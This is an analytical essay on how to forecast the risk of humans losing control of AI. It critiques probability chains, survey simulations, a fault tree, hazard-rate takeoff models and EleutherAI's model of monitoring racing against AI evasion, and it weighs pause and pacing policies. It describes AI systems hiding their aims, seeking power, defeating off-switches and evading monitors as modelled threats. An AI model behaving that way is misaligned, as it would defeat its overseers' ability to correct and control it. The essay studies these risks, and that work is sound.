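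For ten steps to have even a 50% chance of all happening, their probabilities must average about 93%. Someone who never gives a step more than 80% can't get a total above 10.7%, whatever the subject. Ten steps averaging about 58% are enough to produce the 0.4% that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reached. Small errors in the same direction would have had a large effect on their result, though this doesn't show that their probabilities were too low.

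Splitting a step in two is a useful test of a forecast. If a forecaster gives a step 80% and then divides it into two equally likely parts, each part needs about 89% to keep the total at 80%. Someone who gives both parts 80% has lowered the total to 64% without learning anything. Kaufman found a similar problem in his first attempt, where the various "other" reasons for failure added up to a 75% chance of failing. He reduced that figure in a later version.

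The direction of the error depends on how the forecaster frames the question. If catastrophe requires five steps, each with a 60% chance, multiplying them gives a 7.8% chance of catastrophe. If the forecaster instead lists five things that must all go right for humanity to stay in control, and gives each a 60% chance, the chance of losing control is 92.2%. A forecaster could write both chains and check whether the answers agree.

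### The case for breaking a forecast into steps

Yudkowsky recommends abandoning the method. Kaufman thinks it is usually better than guessing the probability of a large, uncertain event in one go, because people have little to base such a guess on. Working through the steps makes people think about what could go wrong.

His example of success is how companies predict online sales. They estimate what share of visitors will click on a product, what share of those will put it in the basket, and what share of those will pay. He says multiplying these shares predicts sales much better than a single guess. A comment under Yudkowsky's essay quotes a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who recalled that the top forecasters used decomposition "all the time".

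The sales example is only loosely comparable to forecasting loss of control. A company can measure each step on thousands of customers, and the measurements are automatically conditional because only people who reached the basket can pay. Nobody has data on how often misaligned superhuman systems escape control. The tournament example is closer, although its questions usually resolved within months and its chains of steps were probably shorter.

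Neither Yudkowsky nor Kaufman had a systematic comparison. Yudkowsky gave two examples of failure, and Kaufman ended by asking for more cases on either side. In the meantime, a forecaster can use a chain to find where they disagree with someone else, and check its product against a direct estimate of the whole event.

### Alex Bates's simulation

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, which Alex Bates wrote for a 2022 contest held by the Future Fund, a charitable fund, reports a survey that allows such a check. Bates, who works in health economics, asked 42 readers of online forums that discuss AI risk for probabilities based on Carlsmith's premises. The questions assumed that someone invents AGI and set no deadline for the catastrophe.

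| Step, given the steps before it | All 42 | 14 self-described experts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems much harder to build at first | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI gains the power to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 57.0% | 75.9% |
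| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the steps | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Direct answer about the whole event | 23.2% | 39.1% |

In both groups the product is lower than the direct answer, by about a fifth in the first and a quarter in the second. Yudkowsky's argument predicts a gap in this direction, but his examples suggest a much larger one. The comparison is rough, because multiplying a group's average answers is different from averaging each person's product.

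Bates thought that averaging the answers for each step hid the most important fact about the survey, which was how widely people disagreed. The essay uses a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had applied to the question of why humans see no sign of alien civilisations. A computer picks one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps, multiplies the six answers, and repeats this 5,000 times.

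Just over half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% of them were 50% or higher. The distribution leans towards low values because one low probability makes the whole product small, and multiplying by a high probability cannot raise it again. For example, four draws of 60% and one of 10% give 1.3%, and a sixth draw of 100% leaves that unchanged. Bates concluded that the risk is more likely than not below 3%, and gave 1.6% as the best single estimate.

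### Why 1.6% is not the probability

Bates got the 1.6% by taking the geometric mean of the odds, p ÷ (1 − p), and converting it back into a probability. The geometric mean of 5,000 numbers is the 5,000th root of their product. The arithmetic mean of the results, or ordinary average, was about 9.6%.

Critics objected that when the risk of an event is uncertain, its probability is the arithmetic mean of the possible risks, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is equally likely to be 20% or 0.2%. Out of 1,000 such futures, the 500 with the higher risk contain 100 catastrophes and the other 500 contain one, so the probability is 101 in 1,000, or 10.1%. The geometric mean of 20% and 0.2% is 2%, and a bookmaker who accepted bets on catastrophe at those odds would expect to lose money.

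The simulation's own results lead to the same conclusion. If there is a 5% chance that the risk is at least 50%, that alone adds at least 2.5 percentage points to the total, so the total can't be 1.6%.

In some large tests, the geometric mean of odds has been a good way to combine several forecasters' opinions about the same question. But Bates described the results as an average over possible worlds, which is different from an average of opinions. In the discussion that followed, Bates called the preference for the geometric mean weak and said that the distribution mattered more.

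Uncertainty about the steps does not by itself lower the arithmetic mean. When the computer draws each step independently, the arithmetic mean of the products equals the product of the steps' arithmetic means. The survey's 18.7% is higher than the simulation's 9.6% because Bates averaged the answers to each question with the geometric mean of odds, which gives great weight to answers like 99.9%. The 1.6% is also a geometric mean of odds, but it is taken over the 5,000 products. The estimate therefore fell from 18.7% to 1.6% because the averaging came after the multiplication instead of before it. With arithmetic means, this change in order would have made almost no difference.

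Another problem with drawing the answers independently is that it mixes one person's pessimism with another's optimism. Bates later multiplied each respondent's own six answers together, and the arithmetic mean of those products was about 17.3%. Independent draws had given a mean almost 50% lower, although missing answers may explain part of the difference. If the pessimists' view of the world is coherent and might be right, the forecaster should keep each person's answers together.

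The headline estimate also depended heavily on a few people's answers. When Bates removed the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

Bates's point about the distribution still holds despite these objections. In a comment, Bates compared the problem to a house with a 10% yearly risk of an electrical fire. A builder then says that houses wired by one careless electrician have a 50% risk and all others have about 1%. An insurer who can't tell the houses apart should still charge for the average risk, but the owner should find out who did the wiring, because the right response is to replace it if the careless electrician did it and to do almost nothing otherwise. Similarly, research that shows whether alignment is hard could be very valuable even if it leaves today's average forecast unchanged.

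### A network instead of a chain

At about the same time, Toby Pilditch, a specialist in modelling complex inferences, instead used a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to their effects. Each effect has a table that gives its probability for every combination of its causes. The network can show one cause influencing several later events, which a simple list of averages can't.

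Five of the model's 11 propositions are inputs, such as whether a viable design for AGI exists (65% by 2070) and whether the systems around it would give it enough power to cause an existential catastrophe (20%). The model uses these to calculate how likely it is that AGI would have misaligned goals, escape control and have enough power, that people would want it, and that they would build it. A computer ran the calculation 10,000 times for each year, varying the inputs each time.

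The model gives a 31.6% chance that someone builds AGI by 2070 and a 1.68% chance that misaligned AGI causes an existential catastrophe by then. If someone does build AGI, the risk of catastrophe by 2070 is 5.32%, with a standard deviation of 3.42 percentage points across the runs. The standard deviation describes the spread that the chosen inputs produce.

Two features of the structure push the forecast in opposite directions:

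- Misaligned goals and escape from control both require a viable design. In the central case for 2070, each has a 44% probability, and multiplying them as if they were unrelated gives about 20%. With the shared cause included, the probability of both is 31%.
- People who can see that a system is misaligned and uncontrollable mostly don't want it. The model puts the chance of a strong incentive at 80% if they can't see the danger and 1% if they can. Replacing this link with a flat 80% would raise the central forecast for 2070 from about 1.6% to 2.9%.

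The second feature is reasonable, but the 1% is doubtful. Pilditch calls the incentive probabilities speculative, and 1% allows very little chance that a company sees a danger, thinks it has fixed it and goes ahead. The 20% for surrounding systems is just as uncertain and matters more, because doubling it would double the forecast for 2070.

Pilditch also argues that leaving out a cause produces errors. In Pilditch's example, AGI has a 30% chance of being feasible, and someone builds it 80% of the time when it is, so the chance of AGI is 24%. Adding incentives as a second cause reduces this to 17%. But the new numbers imply that someone builds feasible AGI only 56% of the time, so the example changes the forecaster's estimate as well as the model's structure. If the 80% had already averaged over worlds with and without incentives, adding the cause would have left the answer at 24%, so more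 detail helps when it reveals that the original number was wrong.

The network's 1.68% and Bates's 1.6% measure different things, so the similarity that Pilditch remarked on is not direct support for the 1.6%. Bates's figure is conditional on AGI existing, has no deadline and uses a geometric mean, while the network's covers all futures up to 2070, including those without AGI.

### The 2026 fault-tree study

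A study published in June 2026 uses a fault tree, an engineering diagram that traces how smaller failures lead to a major accident. The study identifies six threats that could lead to loss of control by 2070. Each has a starting probability and must get past two or three barriers, such as safety tests or limits on computing power. The study multiplies the starting probability by the probability of getting past each barrier to find the probability of each route, then adds the routes' probabilities to get the total.

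| Threat | Starting probability | Chance that each barrier fails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI repeatedly improves itself | 15% | 60%, 40%, 45% | 1.6% |
| AI seeks power and resources | 18% | 50%, 55%, 40% | 2.0% |
| AI hides its real aims | 20% | 60%, 50%, 45% | 2.7% |
| AI's values become impossible to correct | 12% | 55%, 50%, 45% | 1.5% |
| AI defeats its off-switches | 14% | 65%, 60%, 40% | 2.2% |
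| People misuse obedient AI | 10% | 45%, 55% | 2.5% |
| Total, before rounding | | | 12.4% |

The researchers then gave each input a range and ran 1,000 simulations. The median was 12.8%, and 90% of the results fell between 11.3% and 14.4%. The researchers describe this range as a sign of consistency, but it is very narrow given that they also report a set of expert estimates for the same event that ran from 10% to 80%.

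The result's range is narrow partly because each barrier's range extends only 10 percentage points either side of its central value. According to the notes, the sources often contain no direct figure, so the researchers inferred one. The simulation also draws all 23 inputs independently, so in a typical run some are high, others are low, and the errors largely cancel out. The total would be 4.3% if every input took its lowest value and 30.1% if every input took its highest.

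Such errors could easily be correlated, for example if the same person is too optimistic about every barrier. In the study's sensitivity test, setting just the six starting probabilities to their lowest values gives 8.2%, and setting them to their highest gives 17.9%, both well outside the reported range.

The range also leaves out any doubt about the structure of the model. Three assumptions are especially important:

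- The barriers in each route fail independently. An AI system clever enough to defeat monitoring may also be clever enough to pass its alignment tests. If the barriers in each route overlapped as much as their failure rates allow, the total would be about 38%.
- The six threats never occur together. A system that hides its aims might also seek power and defeat its off-switches, and the model would count that future three times. Correcting this would lower the total.
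- The barriers will exist. Limits on computing power appear in three routes with a 40% chance of failure. If governments never introduce effective limits, that chance becomes 100%, and the total rises to 21%.

The study makes a separate mistake in estimating how bad loss of control would be. It reports an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale of 1 to 10, describes this as conditional on loss of control, and concludes that later safeguards would work well. But the formula multiplies each consequence by the 12.8% chance that control is lost, so the 1.85 isn't conditional and can't support that conclusion. Without that factor, the central inputs give about 14, which is off the scale because the study adds up six consequences that could all happen at once.

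Running the simulation a million times would estimate the ends of the range more precisely, but it wouldn't address any of these doubts. To account for them, a forecaster has to give some weight to other models. Suppose someone gives half the weight to the study's 12.8%, a quarter to a model that gives 3%, and a quarter to one that gives 35%. The combined forecast is 15.9%, only slightly higher than the study's, but the forecasts behind it differ by more than a factor of ten.

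## How is the risk spread over time once AI speeds up AI research?

A chain of conditional probabilities gives a single total for a whole period, but does not show whether the risk is constant or comes mostly near the end. A forecast for a given date depends heavily on that timing, especially once AI begins to automate AI research and several years of progress could happen in one.

Two models from 2026 describe the stage when AI speeds up AI research. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan calculates a chance of catastrophe for each month. The nonprofit research group EleutherAI instead asks whether people can get better at monitoring AI systems as fast as the systems get better at evading monitoring.

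### Hazard rates

A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. The chances of getting through each month without the event multiply, so at a hazard rate of 1% a month, the chance of getting through a year without it is 0.99^12, or 88.6%. The chance that it happens within the year is therefore 11.4%.

Because the rate can change within a month, the usual formula uses very short intervals. If λ is the hazard rate, the chance of no event in a short interval dt is about 1 − λ dt. Multiplying these chances over the whole period gives e^(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard, or the hazard rate added up over time. The probability of the event is therefore

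P = 1 − e^(−H).

A hazard of 0.01 a month for 12 months gives H = 0.12 and P = 11.3%, almost the same as the monthly calculation.

H can be greater than 1 because it is not a probability. H and P are nearly equal when the risk is small, but they diverge as it grows. A 75% chance of catastrophe leaves a 25% chance of survival, so H = −ln 0.25 = 1.386. The table starts from that figure and multiplies the hazard at every moment by the same factor.

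| Hazard throughout the period | H | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Doubled | 2.773 | 94% |
| Unchanged | 1.386 | 75% |
| Halved | 0.693 | 50% |
| Halved twice | 0.347 | 29% |
| Halved three times | 0.173 | 16% |

Halving the hazard does not halve a 75% risk, because many of the futures that escape one disaster run into another later.

This arithmetic assumes the hazard is the same in every future. Suppose instead that alignment is so hard in 75% of futures that H is 10, and that there is no danger in the rest. The total risk is still 75%, but halving the hazard lowers it only to 74.5%. Making a separate forecast for each level of alignment difficulty avoids this error, as it does with a chain.

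A hazard rate also requires an event with a date. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* concedes that an irreversible AI takeover would be hard to date, because it would probably involve many small steps. An early threshold might be the day a chief executive can no longer turn off the company's data centre, and a late one might be the death of more than a billion people. If those were a year apart, the same takeover would give two very different hazard curves, depending on which threshold was used.

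### Gan's equations

Gan's model covers the takeoff period, from the Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI. It does not forecast when the Automated Coder arrives, so all its results are conditional on that milestone. The catastrophe it models is an irreversible loss of human control, which Gan attributes to misalignment.

Time t runs in months from the arrival of the Automated Coder. The developer's computing power, K, grows exponentially:

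K(t) = K₀ × e^(Gt).

K₀ is the starting amount and G is the growth rate. Gan sets G so that K doubles every six months, which makes it eight times as large after 18 months. At full speed, the developer uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers.

F measures capability. It starts at 0 when the Automated Coder arrives, reaches 1 with top-expert-dominating AI, and grows at the rate

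dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε.

Here x is the share of computing power that goes to capability research. The exponent ε is 0.5, so four times as much computing power doubles the speed of research. The function φ(F) measures how productive research is with help from AI of capability F, and it rises tenfold over the takeoff period. The eightfold growth in computing power multiplies the speed by another √8, or about 2.8, so progress is about 28 times as fast at the end as at the start.

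Meanwhile, safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S:

dS/dt = σ × y(s).

The safety yield, σ, is how much knowledge a month of safety research adds at the usual 5% share. The function y(s) adjusts this amount for a different share, s. Gan assumes that half of the learning needs no dedicated computing power, because developers learn from the systems they already run. The other half grows with the square root of the share, so quadrupling the usual share speeds up learning by 50%.

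The hazard rate combines all of these:

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S).

- h(F) is the state hazard, the monthly danger of having a model of capability F in use. The longer the model runs, the more chances it has to act against its developers' intentions.
- k(F) is the step hazard, the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It applies to each unit of capability gained, so multiplying it by dF/dt turns it into a monthly rate.
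- e^(−S) is the protection from safety knowledge. Adding 0.693 to S halves both kinds of hazard for all later models.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks in 2014. Gan compares them to the dangers of a climbing expedition, where each day at high altitude carries some risk (a state risk) and so does each stretch of the climb (a step risk). A slower climb adds days but not stretches. Similarly, a slower takeoff adds state hazard, but it also gives safety research more time to reduce both hazards. Which effect is larger depends mostly on σ.

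### Fitting the model to three judgments

Gan takes the main targets from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. In that example, risk assessors estimate that the takeoff period would last 18 months at full speed and carry a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover. They think a system of government risk limits could lower that chance to around 40%. The AI Futures Project gave these numbers "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about takeoff speed and the difficulty of alignment.

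| Quantity | Value | Where Gan gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Length of takeoff at full speed | 18 months | AI Futures Project's example |
| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | AI Futures Project's example |
| Growth of computing power | Doubles every 6 months | Assumption |
| Gain in research productivity from better AI | Tenfold | Assumption |
| State hazard's share of the total | Half | Assumption |
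| Share of hazard in the upper half of the capability range | Three quarters | Assumption |
| Later hazard that a month of safety research removes | 8.3% | Fitted to the example's 40% |

For the first two fits, Gan scales φ so that F reaches 1 in month 18, and scales the hazard so that H comes to 1.386.

To calculate the safety yield, σ, Gan treats the 40% risk as the result of a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, during which safety research continues at its usual share and computing power does not grow. A 40% risk corresponds to a cumulative hazard, H, of 0.511. With σ at 0.0861, the year of research multiplies all later hazard by e^(−12 × 0.0861), or 0.356, which lowers the cumulative hazard from 1.386 to 0.493. The pause also keeps the first model in use for an extra year, which adds 0.018 and brings the total to 0.511.

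The AI Futures Project's 40% did not describe a pause of this kind, and Gan calls the substitution a modelling assumption. The yield is also very sensitive to the guess behind it. With 60% instead of 40%, the same method would have given a yield of 3.6% a month, less than half as much.

The 75% risk is an input to Gan's model, so the model is not evidence for it. Gan treats 75% as the upper end of a range and also runs the model with a 25% risk, which gives a cumulative hazard of 0.288, about a fifth of the hazard at 75%.

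Some of the model's assumptions can be compared with real data. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, reports that Anthropic's spending on computing power doubled about every six months from mid-2025 to mid-2026, and calls this a fast case. Paying customers accounted for at most 27–38% of that spending, somewhat less than the 45% assumed in the model.

### Why most of the hazard falls in the last three months

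In Gan's model, three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls after month 15.1, partly because progress accelerates. F takes 15.1 months to reach 0.5 but only 2.9 more to reach 1. Even if every gain in capability were equally dangerous, half of the hazard would fall in those last 2.9 months.

The rest comes from assuming that later gains are more dangerous. Gan makes the hazard per unit of capability triple over the lower half of the range and triple again over the upper half, which puts 75% of the total hazard in the upper half. The AI Futures Project also thinks the early stages might carry less risk than the later ones, but nobody has data on how steeply the risk would rise.

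Gan's equations give the following risk up to each date.

| Months since the Automated Coder | Capability index F | Cumulative hazard H | Chance of catastrophe so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 4% |
| 12 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 15% |
| 15 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 29% |
| 18 | 1.00 | 1.39 | 75% |

If no catastrophe has happened by month 15, the chance of one in the next three months is 65%. By the end of those three months, the hazard rate is 1.20 a month, which would give a 70% risk if it held for a full month.

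A forecast with a deadline needs this curve as well as an arrival date. If the Automated Coder arrives a year before the deadline, the risk by the deadline is 15%. If the same total hazard were spread evenly over the 18 months, the risk would be 60%.

A curve this steep also makes an average arrival date misleading. Suppose the Automated Coder is equally likely to arrive 18 months or 6 months before the deadline. The risk by the deadline is then 0.5 × 75% + 0.5 × 4%, or about 40%. A forecaster who used the average of 12 months would report 15%.

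A longer takeoff would not spread the risk much more evenly. Gan also fits the model to a 36-month takeoff, and in that version three quarters of the hazard falls in roughly the last four months.

The equations can also describe a plateau during takeoff. If progress stopped halfway, at month 15.1, the step hazard would disappear, but the models already in use would still carry a state hazard of about 5% a month, which would fall as safety knowledge grew. Over the next year, the total risk would rise from 29% to 53%, so a plateau at that stage would be much less reassuring than one before the Automated Coder.

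### The productivity of safety research

At the fitted yield, 18 months of safety research cuts the hazard of the final model from 5.6 to 1.20 a month. A different yield changes the forecast even if the models are just as dangerous. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates that a 25% higher yield would lower the full-speed risk from 75% to 63%. The same equations give the other rows of this table.

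| Safety yield | Chance of catastrophe at full speed |
|---|---|
| Zero | More than 99% |
| Half the fitted value | 94% |
| Fitted value | 75% |
| 1.25 times the fitted value | 63% |
| Twice the fitted value | 32% |

Gan points out that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that today's models make this research far more productive than it was a few years ago. Even if he is right, forecasters still don't know whether a month of work removes 2% or 15% of the later hazard.

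Knowing the full-speed risk would not be enough to determine the yield either. Very dangerous models combined with productive safety research could produce a 75% risk, and so could less dangerous models combined with useless research. A slower takeoff could lower the risk substantially in the first case, but in the second it would mostly prolong the exposure. In Gan's calibration, only the 40% guess distinguishes between the two cases.

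The model also assumes that knowledge from early systems protects people equally well against later ones. A method for detecting deception in the Automated Coder might fail on a system that thinks very differently. Gan tests versions in which half of the knowledge loses its value over the takeoff period, but has no data showing which version is more accurate.

### EleutherAI's model of competing improvements

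EleutherAI's model, published in August 2026, tracks the AI labour that goes into building the next generation of AI, and has no monthly hazard rate. It divides this labour into cooperative labour, which helps people oversee and correct later systems, and uncooperative labour, which makes later systems harder to oversee and passes the same tendency on to them. A single AI system can contribute both kinds, because the model classifies behaviour task by task.

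The uncooperative pool grows when developers and cooperative AI systems accidentally produce uncooperative behaviour, which EleutherAI calls leakage. It also grows when uncooperative systems spread their own traits, for instance by influencing the training of their successors. People and cooperative AI shrink the pool by finding and fixing misbehaviour. They have to keep improving their monitoring because uncooperative systems work on evading it and AI becomes harder to monitor as it grows more complex.

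While monitoring keeps up, most AI labour stays cooperative and helps to improve the monitoring. If monitoring falls behind, more uncooperative labour survives, some of it goes into evasion, and overseers have less reliable help, so monitoring falls further behind. Past a certain balance of rates, uncooperative labour takes over. EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, a short explainer, notes that small changes to the central estimates are enough to cross that point.

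With the central estimates, uncooperative behaviour starts at 5% of AI labour and levels off at about 25%. EleutherAI treats anything above 10% as high risk, though it admits this threshold is somewhat arbitrary. When it ran the model many times with seven uncertain parameters drawn from wide ranges, the share stayed below 10% in 35% of the runs.

The other 65% is not a probability of losing control, because some of those runs settle only slightly above the line and the ranges are mostly guesses. The model is also least reliable when the uncooperative share is high. It leaves out companies responding by moving resources from building AI to safety, and uncooperative systems openly attacking the cooperative ones.

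The runs that go badly usually do so gradually, with no single moment when people hand over control. Among those that end above 20%, the median run crosses 20% about 1.4 years after AI contributes as much to AI development as humans do. A quarter cross it within about five months, and another quarter take more than three years. The change is gradual partly because EleutherAI kept the model's rates constant, and a sudden jump in leakage would cause an abrupt failure. When EleutherAI let leakage and the spread of uncooperative traits vary randomly over time, the share of safe runs fell from 35% to between 20% and 29%, because a temporary surge in either can do permanent damage.

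The weakest assumption is that all misbehaviour spreads itself. EleutherAI accepts that this is untrue today but expects it to become truer as AI takes over more of its own development. If only a tenth of misbehaviour spread itself, the uncooperative share would end up at about 1.5% instead of 25%. Whether the central forecast is alarming therefore depends largely on this expected change.

### Where the two models disagree

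The models make opposite assumptions about whether safety work keeps pace with AI. In Gan's baseline, safety knowledge grows by the same amount each month, so a nine-month takeoff would leave time for only half as much as an 18-month one. In EleutherAI's model, monitoring improves as AI labour grows, so a fast takeoff and a slow one follow exactly the same path and differ only in their dates.

The truth probably lies between these two assumptions. AI can already run many safety tests without waiting for people, which supports EleutherAI's assumption. But people still have to decide what a worrying result means and whether to withdraw a model, which may take weeks however fast the AI is. EleutherAI acknowledges that limits on human speed could break the link between AI growth and how quickly developers replace their systems. If that happens, a faster takeoff would be more dangerous than its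 model implies.

The models also use probability differently. In Gan's model, a catastrophe remains a matter of chance even if the forecaster knows every parameter. In EleutherAI's main runs, the parameters fully determine the outcome, so the initial 35% chance that a run stays safe reflects only uncertainty about their values. New evidence can therefore change the forecast a lot. The chance rises to 60% if observed misbehaviour is no higher than today's level when AI and human contributions are equal, and falls to 29% if it is higher. Even low observed misbehaviour leaves considerable doubt, because every safe run has a dangerous counterpart in which observed misbehaviour looks almost the same.

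### Shared assumptions and missing measurements

Both models take the growth of AI as given. Their baseline forecasts assume that a frightening incident would not make investors withdraw or governments intervene, though users can change this in the settings. Both focus mainly on AI systems that act against their developers' wishes, and neither has a separate path for catastrophes that people cause deliberately with obedient AI.

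Gan and EleutherAI treat the period after takeoff differently. Gan's baseline stops counting hazard once top-expert-dominating AI arrives, so the 75% covers only the takeoff period. Stopping there assumes, optimistically, that such a system, if still under control, can help align its successors. EleutherAI follows the uncooperative share until it settles.

EleutherAI has better data for some of its inputs. Monitoring by OpenAI and simulated tests by Google DeepMind suggest that 1–5% of AI behaviour is detectably uncooperative. EleutherAI uses 2.5% and assumes that monitors catch half of all uncooperative behaviour, so its starting share is 5%. The evidence on how much monitors catch is indirect, and estimates range from 30% to 90%.

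Nobody has measured how well uncooperative traits spread under real conditions, or how often AI-led development produces them by accident. EleutherAI assumes that uncooperative labour reproduces as well as cooperative labour, and that AI systems doing development accidentally produce uncooperative traits at the same rate as human developers. It gives evasion a twofold advantage over monitoring, but says it has no strong reason to reject a tenfold advantage.

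Developers could narrow some of these gaps by keeping old models and retesting them with newer methods. Anthropic has published repeated audits of several models, and the same model's misbehaviour score tends to rise as the audits improve. This suggests that earlier audits missed some misbehaviour, although Anthropic also changed the AI models that do the scoring. If an old model's scores stopped rising, researchers could estimate how much the original audit had missed.

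Gan's safety yield seems harder to measure. The closest available figure is EleutherAI's estimate, also from Anthropic's audits, that scores for known kinds of misbehaviour halve about every four months. They therefore fall by 16% a month, roughly twice Gan's 8.3%. But the audits cover misbehaviour that developers already know how to look for, while the hazard in Gan's model comes largely from future systems whose faults nobody has seen. Scores could keep falling at that rate while the danger from those systems stayed the same.

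## How much does the forecast change with policy?

Governments and companies may decide to slow AI development. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI development, and in November Anthropic postponed part of its own work. An unconditional forecast needs the probability of each such policy and the risk of losing control under it. The risk is harder to state correctly than the probability, because the risk given that a policy happens can differ from the risk if someone imposes that policy.

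### Seeing a pause and causing one

"What is the risk if governments pause AI development?" is an ambiguous question. It can mean the risk in futures where governments do pause, or the risk if someone made them pause. The answers differ when whatever leads to a pause also affects the danger. Similarly, people in hospital die at a higher rate than people at home because they are sicker, even though treatment saves lives.

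In this invented example, governments are more likely to pause in futures that are already dangerous, because alarming incidents push them to act.

| | Dangerous futures (30% of all) | Calm futures (70% of all) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that governments pause | 60% | 10% |
| Risk of losing control without a pause | 60% | 5% |
| Risk of losing control with a pause | 30% | 2.5% |

The pause halves the risk whether or not the future is dangerous. Out of 1,000 futures, governments pause in 250, and 180 of those are dangerous. Humans lose control in about 56 of the 250, or 22%. In the 750 futures without a pause, only 120 are dangerous, and humans lose control in about 104, or 14%. Someone who compared only the two percentages would wrongly conclude that pausing raises the risk.

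To find the effect of a pause, the forecaster has to impose it on every future and leave the mix of dangerous and calm ones alone. If L is loss of control, the usual notation is P(L | do(pause)), where "do" marks an action from outside:

P(L | do(pause)) = P(dangerous) × P(L | pause, dangerous) + P(calm) × P(L | pause, calm).

This gives 0.30 × 30% + 0.70 × 2.5%, or about 11%. Without a pause, the same calculation gives 21.5%. The ordinary conditional probability, P(L | pause), uses the same two risks but weights the dangerous futures at 72%, which is their share of the futures with a pause.

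Someone who knows only that governments have paused should put the risk at 22%, but a minister deciding whether to pause should compare 11% with 21.5%.

The correction works only if the forecaster has identified everything that affects both the chance of a pause and the danger, which is difficult. The bias can also go in the opposite direction and make a pause look more effective than it is. Governments that manage to agree on a pause may be unusually competent, and might have kept control without one. Their competence would then be part of the reason that risk is low in futures with a pause.

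### When publishing a forecast changes it

A widely read forecast could also change the policy it assumes. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, millions of people read the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, including US Vice President JD Vance. The employees' letter followed the group's next big scenario, and Daniel Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he found the letter very encouraging. Nobody has shown that either scenario changed a government's decision.

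Suppose the risk is 20% under current policy and 8% under strict rules, and that a more alarming forecast makes strict rules more likely. If the published forecast is r, let the chance of strict rules be 10% plus twice r. Publishing 20% makes strict rules 50% likely, so the true risk falls to 14%. Publishing 14% instead makes them 38% likely, and the true risk rises to 15.4%. The only forecast that remains correct after publication is 15.2%, the solution of

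r = 0.20 − 0.12 × (0.10 + 2r).

Nobody knows how readers will respond to the forecast. A government that expects superintelligence within three years might even respond in the opposite way and try to build it first. It is safer to publish the 20% and 8% forecasts separately, since each can stay correct whichever policy readers choose.

### Four options for slowing American companies

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed four ways for the US government to pace AI development at home. It suggested starting with the simplest and moving towards the more demanding ones, but using either the second or the third, not both.

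1. **A temporary pause.** Companies stop improving their most capable models, including those they use only internally. The government could enforce this by requiring them to spend all their computing power on serving customers.
2. **Minimum shares of computing power.** Companies might have to spend at least 70% on customers and 25% on safety research, which leaves 5% for making AI more capable. They would have to publish nearly all the code and results of the safety research, so they would gain little by passing off other work as safety research.
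3. **Older AI for AI research.** Companies may use an AI model in their own research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier.
4. **A limit on risk.** Independent assessors with the same access as employees estimate the existential risk from each company's operations, and the government sets a maximum, such as 1% a month.

The fourth option would require each company to make a safety case, which is an argument backed by evidence that its work is safe enough. In the worked example that Gan uses, this system of risk limits lowers the chance of irreversible AI takeover from 75% to about 40%. The US stays ahead of China in the example, which assumes three leading companies. The group says the 40% corresponds to an average risk of roughly 1% a month from each company.

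The group's 1% is rounded up generously. At 1% a month each, three companies would reach a total risk of 40% in 17 months, but takeoff takes 18 months even at full speed, and the regime is meant to slow it. If takeoff lasted 30 months, each company would have to average less than 0.6% a month. Both rates are very high by the standards of other industries. The AI Futures Project notes that US aviation rules allow about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

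In August the group considered a limit on risk the best option if the government could carry it out well. Such a limit slows companies most when the danger is greatest, whereas a fixed share of computing power adds most of its delay early in takeoff, when the AI is weaker. The limit also gives companies a reason to take other steps, such as withdrawing a model they catch misbehaving or choosing a less efficient design that is easier to monitor.

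By November, Westover (2026) was arguing on the group's own blog, in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, that it should not be used yet because nobody knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Assessors would have to rely on loose judgement and companies would pressure them, so dangerous work would probably continue with official approval. The regime would also miss some dangers, since a company with poor security could have its methods stolen without deploying a risky model. Westover would start with blunter rules, such as keeping any AI from the last six months out of AI research.

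These doubts affect the 40% estimate because it applies only if the regime works. If a forecaster thinks the regime is equally likely to work as intended or to change nothing, the risk under it is 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 75%, or 57.5%.

### Plan A

*AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project that preceded the employees' letter, describes a much larger intervention called Plan A. In the story, the US and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They let AI advance slowly to the level of top human experts, pause there in 2035, and resume in 2040. Without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030.

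80,000 Hours lists four principles behind the plan:

- Buy time, by forbidding the rapid progress that comes from automating AI research.
- Make AI research public, so that outsiders can check its safety and each country can see what the other is doing.
- Let companies in several countries reach similar levels of capability, so that no single one gains overwhelming power.
- Keep the progress reversible. If the deal breaks down, the countries destroy the computing power they have built since signing it.

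The last principle is included because chips accumulate during a slowdown. Kokotajlo expects that countries returning to a race might have 10 or even 100 times as much computing power as when they stopped, so the race would be faster than the one they avoided. He is fairly optimistic about verification because about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments can declare and inspect.

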